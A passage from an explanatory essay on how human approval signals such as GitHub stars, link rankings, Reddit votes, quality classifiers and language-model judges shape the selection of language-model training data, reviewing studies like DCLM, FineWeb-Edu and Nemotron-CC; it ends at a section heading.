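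Their explanation fits the training loss, since uniform text is easier to predict, but it remains a hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that the tests consist of small self-contained exercises, and beginners and hobbyists probably publish many of these in repositories that nobody stars. Popular repositories are more often large tools and libraries, whose files rarely resemble such exercises. If so, the star filter removed the code most similar to the tests, and a test on maintaining large programs might have given a different result.

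Neither experiment shows whether starred code contains fewer errors. Both measured the programs that a trained model writes, and a model can get worse because its training data became narrower, even if the data also became more accurate. Measuring the keep rates would require running the starred and unstarred code and counting the faults. The experiments do undermine the practical case for filtering by stars, because developers had adopted the rule in the hope of getting better models.

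The main favourable result comes from Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues first filtered its code with a set of rules that removes licence notices, files full of numbers and similar clutter. They then added a second set, which removes repositories with few or no stars, files with too many or too few comments, and web pages with little code. With both sets, a 1.2-billion-parameter model predicted unseen code better and did better on general benchmarks. But they tested the second set only as a whole, so the comment rule may have produced the gain while the star rule did some harm. They also measured how well the model predicted code, whereas Ben Allal and colleagues counted working programs, because they explain that models at this stage cannot yet write programs that run.

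Huang and colleagues still used stars to choose between duplicate files. Nearly 75% of the files they collected were exact copies of other files, and from each group of copies they kept the one with the most stars and the most recent change. This choice doesn't affect the code when the copies are exact, but they applied the same rule to near-copies, where it determines which version of a program the model is trained on. If a popular project contains a bug that somebody fixed in an obscure copy, the rule will tend to keep the version with the bug.

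The Chinese company StepFun used stars more selectively for its 2026 model, Step 3.5 Flash. It cleaned ordinary code with a relaxed version of OpenCoder's process, which kept files that broke up to six rules. It set a threshold of at least ten stars only for records of how programmers work together, such as bug reports, proposed changes and the discussion around them. A star threshold makes more sense for these records because a project that nobody has noticed rarely has anyone to report its bugs or review its changes. Stars therefore help to find projects with such records, whether or not their code is any better.

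### Links as votes

A link from one site to another is the oldest approval signal on the web, and search engines have long counted links as votes. The best-known method, PageRank, gives more weight to votes from sites that have themselves received many. In the simplified form that Common Crawl gives on its rankings page, the score of a site $v$ is

$$PR(v) = \sum_{u \to v} \frac{PR(u)}{L(u)}$$

where the sum runs over the sites $u$ that link to $v$, and $L(u)$ is the number of links that $u$ gives out. A site with a score of 6 that links to three others passes 2 to each of them. This is an attempt to find the people whose judgment counts, like Coady's neighbour who knows which forecasters are good. But a site earns its standing from links too, so a group of sites that admire one another can all score well while being wrong about the same things. Spammers exploit this by building clusters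 of pages that link to each other.

When Common Crawl (2017) built its first map of links between websites, it calculated both PageRank and harmonic centrality, the distance-based measure that guides its crawler. The map covered 385 million hosts (addresses such as en.wikipedia.org) and 2.5 billion links. Common Crawl found harmonic centrality less open to spam than PageRank. It reported that in late 2018 it looked for new pages in the lists that sites publish for crawlers, taking those lists only from sites within the 60 million highest-ranking domains.

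A list of 60 million domains includes many obscure sites, so this cut alone excluded few well-known ones. The crawler also visits higher-scoring sites more often. A model developer can reweight or discard the pages it collected, but can't keep a page it never fetched. A unique correction on a site with few links is therefore more likely to be lost than a low-scoring comment in a dataset, which a later developer could restore.

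Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested whether links can identify better training text after the crawl. They used *DataComp-LM*, their benchmark for comparing selections of data by training the same model on each. Starting from web text that had passed the usual cleaning rules, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on pages in the top 20% by PageRank. On 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 26.1, against 27.5 for a model trained on the cleaned text without the link filter. On a broader set of 53 tasks, it scored 12.9, against 14.6 without the filter.

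They then divided the text into fifths by PageRank and trained a model on each. The five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, with no steady rise or fall across the ranking, while a model trained on a random sample of the whole scored 27.8. If links tracked quality in either direction, at least one fifth should have beaten the random sample. The fifths more likely did worse because each is less varied than the whole, which is the explanation Huang and colleagues gave for stars. The differences are small, though, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully explore how much scores vary between runs.

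Two features of the test may also have hidden a real effect. First, every page on a host had the same PageRank, so the filter could not separate a newspaper's science reporting from its horoscopes. Second, Common Crawl had already used links to choose what to fetch, so Li and colleagues were applying a link filter to pages that had largely passed one. Their result is weak evidence about the pages the crawler left behind. Links might help a crawler avoid spam but be useless for choosing among the pages it fetches.

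### Signals still in direct use

Links are the approval signal with the widest direct influence in 2025 and 2026. Link-based domain rankings, updated in March 2026, still guide Common Crawl, the main public crawl. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study of 47 language models that found 64% used at least one filtered version of its archive. Developers who start from that archive accept its link-based choices, even if they don't use votes or stars themselves.

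Stars are still used in the limited ways seen in OpenCoder and Step 3.5 Flash, to choose between copies and to set a threshold for project records. The evidence against using them as a general filter for code is fairly consistent, at least for small models. Companies that keep their data secret may use any of these signals.

Reddit votes have moved furthest from their original role. In Olmo 3, released in 2025, votes affect the choice of web pages through the Reddit answers in the classifier's reference set. A page does not need 3 karma to be included, and most of the pages the classifier scored had probably never appeared on Reddit.

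## Classifiers trained to recognise approved text

Many web pages have no votes. WebText held about 8 million documents, while the developers of Olmo 3 had 9.7 billion to choose from after cleaning and deduplication. To assess pages without votes, developers train a quality classifier on a sample of approved text and then run it over everything else. A page that no Reddit user has seen can enter a corpus because its wording resembles that of pages Reddit users liked.

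### A score for every page

The basic method has changed little since 2020. Li and colleagues describe their version in detail. They built it for DataComp-LM, or DCLM for short, in five steps:

1. They chose a reference set of 200,000 texts worth keeping.
2. As a contrast, they drew 200,000 pages at random from web text that had passed the usual cleaning rules.
3. They trained fastText, a small and very fast classifier, to tell the two groups apart by the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each text.
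4. They ran the classifier over the whole pool. Each page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the reference set.
5. They kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages.

The contrast pages are typical of the web. Nobody had judged them to be bad, and some are presumably excellent. The filter still works well by the usual standard. In the test where selecting pages by PageRank made a small model worse, this filter raised the model's score from 27.5 to 30.2, while a filter that asked a language model to assess every page reached 28.6.

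What the score measures follows from Bayes' rule, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues explain in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2026). Let $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability of drawing text $x$ from the reference set and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the web. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of both and makes the best possible use of them, the score is

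$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)} = \frac{r(x)}{1 + r(x)}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

The score increases with the likelihood ratio $r$, so sorting pages by either gives the same order. A high score therefore means that a page is of a kind much more common in the reference set than on the web. The page may still not be typical of the reference set, as some made-up frequencies show.

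| Kind of page | Per 1,000 reference texts | Per 1,000 web pages | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the tides | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| General advice article | 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Shop listing | 2 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Advice articles are ten times as common in this reference set as explanations of the tides, but they score lower because they are also very common on the web. A strict enough filter would keep the explanations of the tides and drop the advice articles.

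Any difference between the two groups can affect the score, even one unrelated to why people approved of the reference texts. For example, Nait Saada and colleagues used OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers to instructions, as the reference set. Its texts are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier learned to give short texts higher quality scores. The bias went away only when they trained the classifier with shorter web pages as the comparison group.

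### From Reddit votes to GPT-3

To train GPT-3, its 2020 successor to GPT-2, OpenAI needed far more text than WebText contained. It used Common Crawl, which it filtered with a classifier whose reference set included WebText. Li and colleagues imitated that reference set by adding Wikipedia and books to a copy of WebText.

OpenAI did not use a fixed cut-off. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, describes the rule: for each page, draw a random number $\tau$ from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one, and keep the page if $\tau > 1 - s$. For the usual software version of this distribution, which starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page works out as

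$$P(\text{keep} \mid s) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. The table gives the result for the mildest and strictest settings that Gao later tested.

| Score | Chance of keeping the page, $\alpha = 1$ | Chance of keeping the page, $\alpha = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 4% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 0.4% |

Under this rule, every page has some chance of being kept. At the strict setting, if a correction appears on a thousand pages with the lowest possible score, about four of those pages would be kept. A correction that appears on only one such page would almost certainly be lost. According to Gao, OpenAI's filter discarded about 98.7% of the data.

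This filter has a fairly direct connection to Reddit's votes. WebText's pages are themselves web pages, namely those that Reddit users posted and voted up to 3 karma. Call that event $A$. If WebText were the whole reference set and the crawl were a fair sample of the web, Bayes' rule would turn the likelihood ratio into

$$r(x) = \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(A)}$$

An ideal classifier would then rank pages by how likely Reddit users were to post and upvote similar ones, although the Wikipedia articles and books in the reference set would make its scores depend less on Reddit users' approval.

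The classifier's predictions reflect only some of what went into the votes. One stray early vote can push a page over the threshold, but stray votes probably fall on all kinds of wording alike, so they largely cancel out over millions of pages. The tastes that most voters share remain, and the classifier passes them on. It loses whatever voters knew about a particular page, which could have made their votes good evidence. If two pages describe the same car repair in much the same vocabulary, and voters who tried both upvoted the one that worked, a classifier that looks only at the wording will still give the two pages nearly the same score.

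### What happened when the filter got stricter

Gao tested the assumption, common among developers at the time, that the more low-scoring text they discarded, the better the rest would be. Gao applied OpenAI's random rule with OpenWebText2, the later copy of WebText, as the reference set. This produced six 40-gigabyte corpora, made by discarding between 41% and 93% of the raw pages, and Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each. Average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell as the filter became stricter. On almost every task, some milder filter produced a better model than the strictest one. Because all six corpora were the same size, a shortage of text cannot explain the decline.

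Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they select hard for it. A mild filter mostly removes pages that score badly because they are poor, but a severe filter also has to choose among decent pages, where a high score may mean only that a page superficially resembles what Reddit users link to.

Gao measured how much of the surviving text resembled books and how much resembled abstracts from PubMed, an index of medical research. The share of book-like text stayed level until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts started to drop earlier. Part of the decline reflects the corpus becoming more like OpenWebText, because Gao used classifiers that distinguished each kind of text from OpenWebText. Still, a filter that favoured good writing of every kind should have raised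 both shares. This filter, trained on what Reddit users had approved, removed text resembling medical research faster than it removed the average page.

### From ExplainLikeImFive to DCLM

Li and colleagues took their approved text from a different part of Reddit, the forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations, others answer, and readers vote. They kept questions with at least three comments and a score of at least 0, and paired each with its highest-scoring answer if that answer scored at least 5. When answers tied, Li and colleagues took the longest.

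This is a strong example of lay evaluation. Someone who needs a simple explanation can usually tell whether it is clear but not whether it is correct, and the same is probably true of many of the voters. A clear but slightly wrong answer may therefore get more votes than a correct one that is hard to follow.

These answers make up only about half of the reference set. The other 100,000 texts come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers for training AI assistants, some of it written by OpenAI's models. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the mixture as dominated by instructions and question-and-answer text, in contrast to the encyclopedias and books that earlier filters used as their standard.

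Li and colleagues compared reference sets by building a classifier from each, filtering the same pool with it, and training 7-billion-parameter models on the results. The columns for 22 and 53 tasks use the same scale as the PageRank test. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Reference set | Keep rate | 22 tasks | 53 tasks | MMLU |
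|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 41.0 | 21.4 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 19.1 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 18.7 | 25.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 10% | 37.5 | 20.0 | 24.4 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 15% | 39.8 | 21.5 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 20% | 38.7 | 20.3 | 24.2 |

Filtering with the three traditional reference sets may have been worse than using no classifier at all. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model of the same size without the classifier filter, and it scored 38.3 on the 22 tasks. The two experiments appear comparable, because the winning filter scored 41.0 in both. If so, keeping the tenth of the web that most resembled Wikipedia or links popular on Reddit made the models worse, much as Gao had found with strict filters.

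### How much the votes contributed

The winning reference set combines voted answers with synthetic instructions. Li and colleagues' appendix on these classifiers describes the four reference sets in the table but no version with only the voted answers or only the instructions, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Other results suggest that votes are neither sufficient nor necessary for a good reference set. OpenWebText2, whose contents were selected using Reddit votes, came last on the 22 tasks. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering with OpenOrca, which doesn't rely on votes, improved their models. The voted answers may still have helped in the winning set.

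There is also a mathematical reason to expect the votes to matter less here than in GPT-3's filter. For the ExplainLikeImFive part of the reference set, let $V$ be the event that an answer wins its vote and so gets chosen. The likelihood ratio then splits into two factors:

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{forum}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)} \times \frac{P(V \mid x)}{P(V)}$$

The factor on the left measures how much a text looks like an answer on this forum, good or bad, and the factor on the right measures the voters' preference among such answers. Since no probability exceeds 1, the voters' factor can't exceed $1/P(V)$. If one answer in ten is chosen, voters can raise the ratio tenfold at most, whereas the forum's style could raise it a hundredfold or more. Voters could lower the ratio by much more than tenfold if they never chose a certain kind of answer.

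Li and colleagues trained the classifier to distinguish winning answers from web pages, which mainly taught it to recognise explanations. A losing answer would probably score well too, because it shares the winners' conversational tone and explanatory structure. To teach a classifier the voters' preferences, a developer would have to contrast winning answers with losing ones.

Two filters with roots in Reddit votes can treat news very differently. News outlets top the list of sites in OpenWebText, so a classifier trained on it should favour their style. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines odd cases from a classifier trained like DCLM's and suggests that the classifier may give news articles lower scores because they are common on the web and almost absent from collections of questions and answers.

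### What Olmo 3 added

Ettinger and colleagues kept both of DCLM's sources for Olmo 3 and added two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat-200k and WildChat-1M, whose names indicate about 200,000 and one million conversations. For contrast they used 30 gigabytes of DCLM's cleaned web text. If they used both collections whole, answers chosen by Reddit voters make up a small minority of the reference set, and most of the human approval behind it comes from the feedback used to train the chatbots.

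Ettinger and colleagues also changed how they use the score. Another classifier first sorts the pages into 24 topics, such as politics or science and technology. They then rank the pages within each topic by quality score and divide them into 20 equal tiers, which makes 480 groups in all. This avoids a shortage of geology pages, because a geology page is ranked only against other science pages and can't be displaced by a cookery page that reads more like a chatbot's writing.

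The approval signal still affects topics indirectly. Ettinger and colleagues set the topic shares for web text using experiments on pages that DCLM's filter had already selected, and expected the results to carry over to their own pool.

Within a topic, a curve determines how many copies of each tier the corpus contains. The area under the curve must match the topic's share of the corpus, and no tier may appear more than seven times. If a topic contributes one copy per page on average and its top tier, a twentieth of the pages, appears seven times, that tier supplies 35% of the topic's text. Ettinger and colleagues report that this kind of repetition works better than a plain cut-off when good text is scarce. For example, a plain cut-off that draws 250 billion tokens from a trillion would take the best quarter once. They got better models by repeating the top 5% and filling the remaining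 space with single copies of other pages.

Compared with DCLM's filter, this arrangement makes approval less important in deciding whether a page is included and more important in deciding how often the model trains on it. The effect on the model could be just as large, because the number of copies enters the odds formula in the same way as a keep rate.

### Better scores without a closer resemblance

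Developers often say they would ideally train on the reference set itself, but it is too small, so they use these filters to find web pages that resemble it. Nait Saada and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford tested this explanation in a study last revised in June 2026. They filtered a large web corpus using several reference sets, keeping different proportions of it, and trained 350-million-parameter models on the filtered data. They measured how many grade-school science questions each model answered correctly and how well it predicted the text of the reference set.

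Accuracy and prediction of the reference set improved together only when the science questions themselves served as the reference set. If the filter worked by resemblance, the two should have improved together with the other reference sets too. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, but it dipped at the strictest settings when the reference set was a collection of mathematical web pages. Prediction of the reference set usually improved at first and then got worse. With OpenOrca and with KnowledgePile, another collection of reference texts, the most strictly filtered models predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

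The likelihood ratio explains how this can happen. If a filter keeps the fraction $k$ of pages whose ratio is above some cut-off $c$, the text that remains has the distribution

$$p_{\text{kept}}(x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{web}}(x)/k & \text{if } r(x) \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter removes a large part of ordinary web text, including pages that resemble the more ordinary members of the reference set, such as the advice articles in the earlier example. The model therefore gets worse at predicting those members. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the filter became stricter, models got better at predicting the top tenth and much worse at predicting the bottom tenth.

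They also tried a method that does aim for resemblance, selecting web pages to match the reference set's proportions. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the resulting models predicted OpenOrca better but answered fewer questions correctly.

In another experiment, they made a reference set large enough to train on from the 20% of web pages that scored highest against OpenOrca. A model trained directly on those pages reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used the same pages as the reference set for a new classifier and trained a model on the top 1% of its selection, which reached 53.8%. So filtering can beat training on the reference set even when that set is large enough to train on.

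Li and colleagues replaced a third of their filtered web text with sources that people tend to admire, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, along with computer code. The model's score fell from 31.1 to 29.9, although the same change had helped models trained on less carefully filtered web text.

### How much approval gets through

Filtering gives the model more text with the features that distinguish approved text from the rest of the web, and perhaps less approved text that looks ordinary. A developer therefore can't conclude from a rise in benchmark scores after filtering that the model has absorbed more approved text.

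Nait Saada and colleagues go further and argue that the main benefit comes from removing bad pages. Even so, people's approval seems to matter, because the choice of approved text affects which pages are removed. In the paper's plots, the lowest-scoring tenth of pages looks quite different from one reference set to another, while pages with middling scores look much alike. The researchers also found that no reference set was best for every task. These experiments used small models and relied heavily on one set of science questions, so the results could differ in a large model.

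The formula for the kept text also limits how much information a filter can contribute. Every kind of page that survives becomes $1/k$ times as common, which corresponds to $\log_2(1/k)$ bits of information per page, or about 3.3 bits at a keep rate of 10%. Only part of that reflects approval, since the rest reflects format, length and subject. Nearly everything specific on a page comes from its author, and the average page in a sample that Li and colleagues examined ran to roughly 1,300 tokens.

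A few bits can still do damage if they all bear on the same question, as with the school board that chose a textbook for its chapter on evolution. A filter based on wording is unlikely to pick out one disputed claim unless the people who hold the unpopular view also write differently, as they sometimes do. For example, if the correction to a popular medical belief appears mainly in research abstracts, a filter that favours friendly explanations will remove the correction more often than the belief.

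### How much text to keep

Later work supports Gao's warning that stricter filtering is not always better, but it does not support any particular limit. With DCLM's reference set, a keep rate of 10% gave better results than 15% or 20% on the 22 tasks, and Li and colleagues used 7% for the last part of their largest training run. Gao had seen average accuracy decline without going below a 7% keep rate, so the effect of stricter filtering depends a good deal on the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues varied the keep rate along with model size and training length, and found no clear trend after allowing for noise.

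Large training runs also have reason to keep more text because a long run on a small selection repeats the same pages many times, and each repetition teaches the model less. Gao, and Nait Saada and colleagues, avoided this problem by making sure there was always enough fresh text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company Reflection published in November about its first open model, describes an experiment that included repetition. Reflection divided its English web text into 20 tiers by quality score and trained models of increasing size on varying numbers of the top tiers. The smallest model did best with the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, and the largest with the top six, or 30%. Since the final model would be far larger, Reflection kept nine tiers, or 45%, and repeated the best pages only about twice.

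These percentages are hard to compare across projects, because each depends on what the developers had already removed. Reflection's cleaning rules had removed 68% of its deduplicated English text before the quality classifier removed anything. But if the best keep rate does rise with scale, the largest models will train on more text that doesn't resemble anything in a reference set, and unpopular corrections will be more likely to stay in the training data.

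Reflection also tested DCLM's classifier and decided against using it. Reflection's staff picked a small set of clearly good and clearly bad pages for the test. When one good page and one bad page were drawn at random, the classifier scored the good page higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reflection instead trained a classifier on several hundred thousand pages that a large language model had labelled as worth keeping or not. In Reflection's tests, models trained on text ranked by the new classifier needed about a quarter less computation to predict general web text equally well.

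## Language models as judges and rewriters of training text

Developers can give a classifier a reference set of good text, or they can describe good text in words and have a language model, called a *model judge*, rate documents against that description. Model judges helped select the private training data of Llama 3 and Phi-3, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) was the first public study of how the technique affects web text on a large scale.

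### How FineWeb-Edu chose its pages

Penedo and colleagues began with FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. They had a large model rate a sample of it and trained a much cheaper model to imitate the ratings:

1. They drew 460,000 random pages and asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to score each from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict the scores of 410,000 of these pages and tested it on the other 50,000.
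3. They ran the classifier over all of FineWeb and rounded each prediction to a whole number.
4. They kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

The result, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original. The classifier consists of a fixed network that turns a page $x$ into a list of numbers $e(x)$, and a linear formula that turns those numbers into a score:

$$\hat{s}(x) = w \cdot e(x) + b$$

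Only $w$ and $b$ came from Llama's ratings. On the test pages, the classifier reproduced Llama's pass-or-fail decisions with an F1 score of 82%. A score of 100% would mean that both passed exactly the same pages.

Llama awarded points one at a time, following a written list of conditions.

| Point | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
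| 2 | Some educational substance, though perhaps superficial or disorganised |
| 3 | Coherent treatment of concepts relevant to school curricula, though perhaps incomplete or too complex for grade school |
| 4 | Clear, consistent, textbook-like material that is not too advanced for grade school |
| 5 | Outstanding material for teaching at primary or grade school, easy to follow and free of complex content |

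None of these conditions requires the page to be correct. A well-organised lesson built on a common misconception could earn all five points, unless Llama detected the error and lowered the score without being instructed to.

Penedo and colleagues aimed at school level because they didn't want Llama to favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. The filter still made the corpus more academic overall. They found that training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 32.3 to 23.4 on papers from the arXiv research archive and raised it from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit text. A filter meant for schools can have this effect because most of the web is not educational at any level.

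The threshold of 3 probably helped too. A page whose concepts are too complex for grade school can earn the third point but not the fourth, so a threshold of 4 would have excluded much more of the advanced text. Even at 3, a small classifier error can push a research abstract below the cut-off, while a simple lesson that deserves a 5 would still pass. The filter may therefore still favour the popular account of a subject when that account is simple and the correction is technical.

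Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised the scores of 1.71-billion-parameter models from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small Chinese models, compares the same two corpora and finds similar gains on exams, but a drop from 34.3% to 31.5% on a test of common sense.

### Approval at second hand

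Meta had trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on human preferences before it rated any web pages. Raters' tastes may therefore have entered pretraining through the judge:

1. Human ratings helped to train the judge.
2. The judge's scores reflect what those ratings rewarded.
3. The corpus consists of pages that the judge scored highly.
4. So lay evaluation influenced the corpus, although no layperson rated the pages in it.

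If this is right, a new model absorbs some of the raters' preferences before its own feedback training begins.

Not every judge has been through feedback training, however. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Data Selection with Language Models for Mathematical Texts*, deliberately used a base model, Qwen-72B. They asked it whether a text showed mathematical intelligence and whether it was suitable for learning mathematics. For each question they compared the model's raw scores for the two possible next words, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$:

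$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Each text's final score was the product of the two probabilities. Rating 11.26 million documents cost about $10,000, whereas Zhang and colleagues estimate that human experts would have cost over $10 million. Models that continued pretraining on the selected text needed about half as many tokens to match the results of models trained on the best earlier selections.

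Zhang and colleagues describe language models as "free from human biases and constraints", which is too strong for a model trained on human writing. Their prompt also begins by telling Qwen that it is ChatGPT. Because a base model continues text, Qwen was in effect predicting how ChatGPT, a model trained with feedback, would answer, based on the text about chatbots in its training data. Feedback training therefore still influenced Qwen's answers, though much less than training Qwen on ratings would have.

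In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) scored passages with Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions on a large collection of language tasks, without feedback training. They asked it whether a passage contained "informative signal for pre-training a large-language model" and used the probability of "yes" as the score. In the prompt, they described an informative passage as one that is well formatted, contains usable knowledge and has no harmful content. Models trained on the selected text outperformed models trained on the whole dataset, even when the filter discarded 90% of it. Flan-T5 also kept some unusual pages that a filter based on predictability would have rejected, such as a detailed account of an art installation in Manchester.

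These experiments show that a judge can be useful without having learned from ratings, but they don't rule out that ratings influence the judgments of one that has.

### What a judge rewards

A judge trained on feedback might still apply the standard in its prompt, and the topics of FineWeb-Edu suggest that Llama largely did. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on entertainment, travel and business. A judge that simply rewarded what people enjoy would probably not have reduced the share of entertainment and travel.

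*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports, however, that when models compared chatbot answers using several written criteria, they weighted some heavily and nearly ignored others. Penedo and colleagues' point system may reduce this problem because it takes the judge through the criteria one by one.

Some of a judge's preferences come from its own pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, the networks that learn to predict raters' choices. They describe two that one developer trained on the same human preferences, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version rated variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version rated variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues traced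 this kind of difference to the base models. The ratings therefore can't account for everything a judge prefers. This only partly weakens the second-hand argument, since people's approval may also have helped to select the text those base models learned from.

Raters' influence is easier to see in a judge's preferences about presentation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test in which five models chose between plain prose and a version of the same content with headings, lists or other visible formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version, choosing it more often than human annotators did. Feedback training could produce this result by amplifying a mild human preference, as Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts, but the test did not isolate the cause. Fake references are more dangerous than formatting because they can make a false page look well supported.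 They sway both model and human judges, according to research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

Judges also differ in their preferences, so a developer who chooses a judge also chooses its preferences. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four models preferred longer answers and the fourth did not, which may reflect differences in training.

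Most of this evidence comes from chatbot answers, but Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested web pages. They had a model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers trained on language models' ratings. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from the other two rose by more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages went from failing the threshold of 3 to passing it. FineWeb-Edu keeps about 9% of FineWeb, so a change of style alone might enlarge the selection by half or more.

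The rewriting may have introduced errors. Some of the increase may also be deserved, because Llama was instructed to give credit for clear and consistent writing. A preference for encyclopedic prose doesn't have to come from raters, either. The judges were presumably pretrained on a lot of Wikipedia text, and developers were using Wikipedia as an example of good text before chatbots existed.

*Seed-Coder* (ByteDance, 2025) describes a similar bias in a filter for programming data. ByteDance wanted to avoid the subjectivity of hand-written rules, so it had DeepSeek-V2-Chat score 222,066 code files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. It then trained a smaller model on those scores and used it to remove roughly the worst 10% of files. Unlike the FineWeb-Edu prompt, ByteDance's criteria mention correctness, since reusable code should be free of logical errors. But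 ByteDance also used a model to score web pages about code, and there the scores favored tidy layout. Shopping sites and documentation scored well, while discussion forums scored poorly despite their valuable content. ByteDance corrected for this imbalance. Programmers often use forums to explain why documentation is wrong, so an uncorrected filter could have removed many useful corrections.

ByteDance still relied partly on human approval. It took its records of how programs change over time only from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars and other signs of activity.

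A direct test of the second-hand argument would have one model judge the same pages with the same prompt before and after feedback training, and count the verdicts that changed. The existing evidence supports a weaker claim, that raters probably influence how a judge model evaluates presentation, along with its instructions and pretraining.

### From the judge's scores to the corpus

The judge affects the selection of most pages only through a simpler model. FineWeb-Edu's classifier can process only 512 tokens at a time, and it learned only the weights of one linear formula from Llama. Like a classifier trained on Reddit users' choices, it probably reproduces the judge's preferences in subject and style, which raters may have influenced, but loses the specialist knowledge that could have made the judge better than a vote.

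Some developers combine several judges so that they depend less on any one. For *Nemotron-CC*, a corpus from the chip company NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) had two other chat models rate the same 460,000 pages for educational value and trained a classifier on each set of ratings. They added DCLM's classifier, which learned partly from popular Reddit answers. Each classifier ranked every page from 0 to 19, and the page received the highest of its three ranks.

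Taking the highest rank helps pages that only one classifier rates highly. When Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with DCLM's on one crawl, both rated highly only 10% of the pages that at least one of them did. The combined filter classed 25% of tokens as high quality, while no single classifier in it classed more than 14%, and models trained on its selection did slightly better on average. Combining three classifiers gives unpopular corrections and popular errors alike three chances to be kept. If all three score technical prose low, combining them does little to help a technical page.

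Su and colleagues then tested the ranks by continuing the training of a partly trained model with extra text from each rank in turn. They grouped the ranks into five quality levels by the model's average score on nine tests. The MiniCPM4 team warns that scores from language models carry those models' biases, and it used a similar check to choose its classifier's examples of good text. It kept a candidate set only if the set clearly improved a nearly finished model. Both projects required text to help a model answer test questions, not just to win a judge's approval. This makes the approval of the judge's original raters less important where the tests have reliable answers, but it gives little protection on subjects the tests don't cover.

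Reflection got the labels for its Beam model's web classifier from "a strong LLM and a handwritten prompt", according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, which does not name the LLM. After tuning the prompt mainly on other examples, Reflection compared the LLM's verdicts with its staff's on a small set of clear cases. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did hardly better than chance on the same set, but this isn't a fair test of its educational judgment because Reflection had picked awkward cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects.

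Reflection gave the judge extra pages in rare formats to label. It had already separated pages on mathematics, code and science, and it used no quality classifier on the mathematics pages. It therefore didn't compare advanced proofs with friendly explanations of everyday subjects, as happens under a single standard for the whole web.

Human judgment entered Beam's filter through the unknown model's training, the prompt and the hand-picked pages. Reflection's staff and the people who wrote FineWeb-Edu's prompt may be experts on training data, but they are laypeople on most subjects that web pages cover. FineWeb-Edu's prompt explicitly favours school-level material, and that choice may have affected the corpus more than any preferences Llama learned from its raters.

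### When the model writes the text

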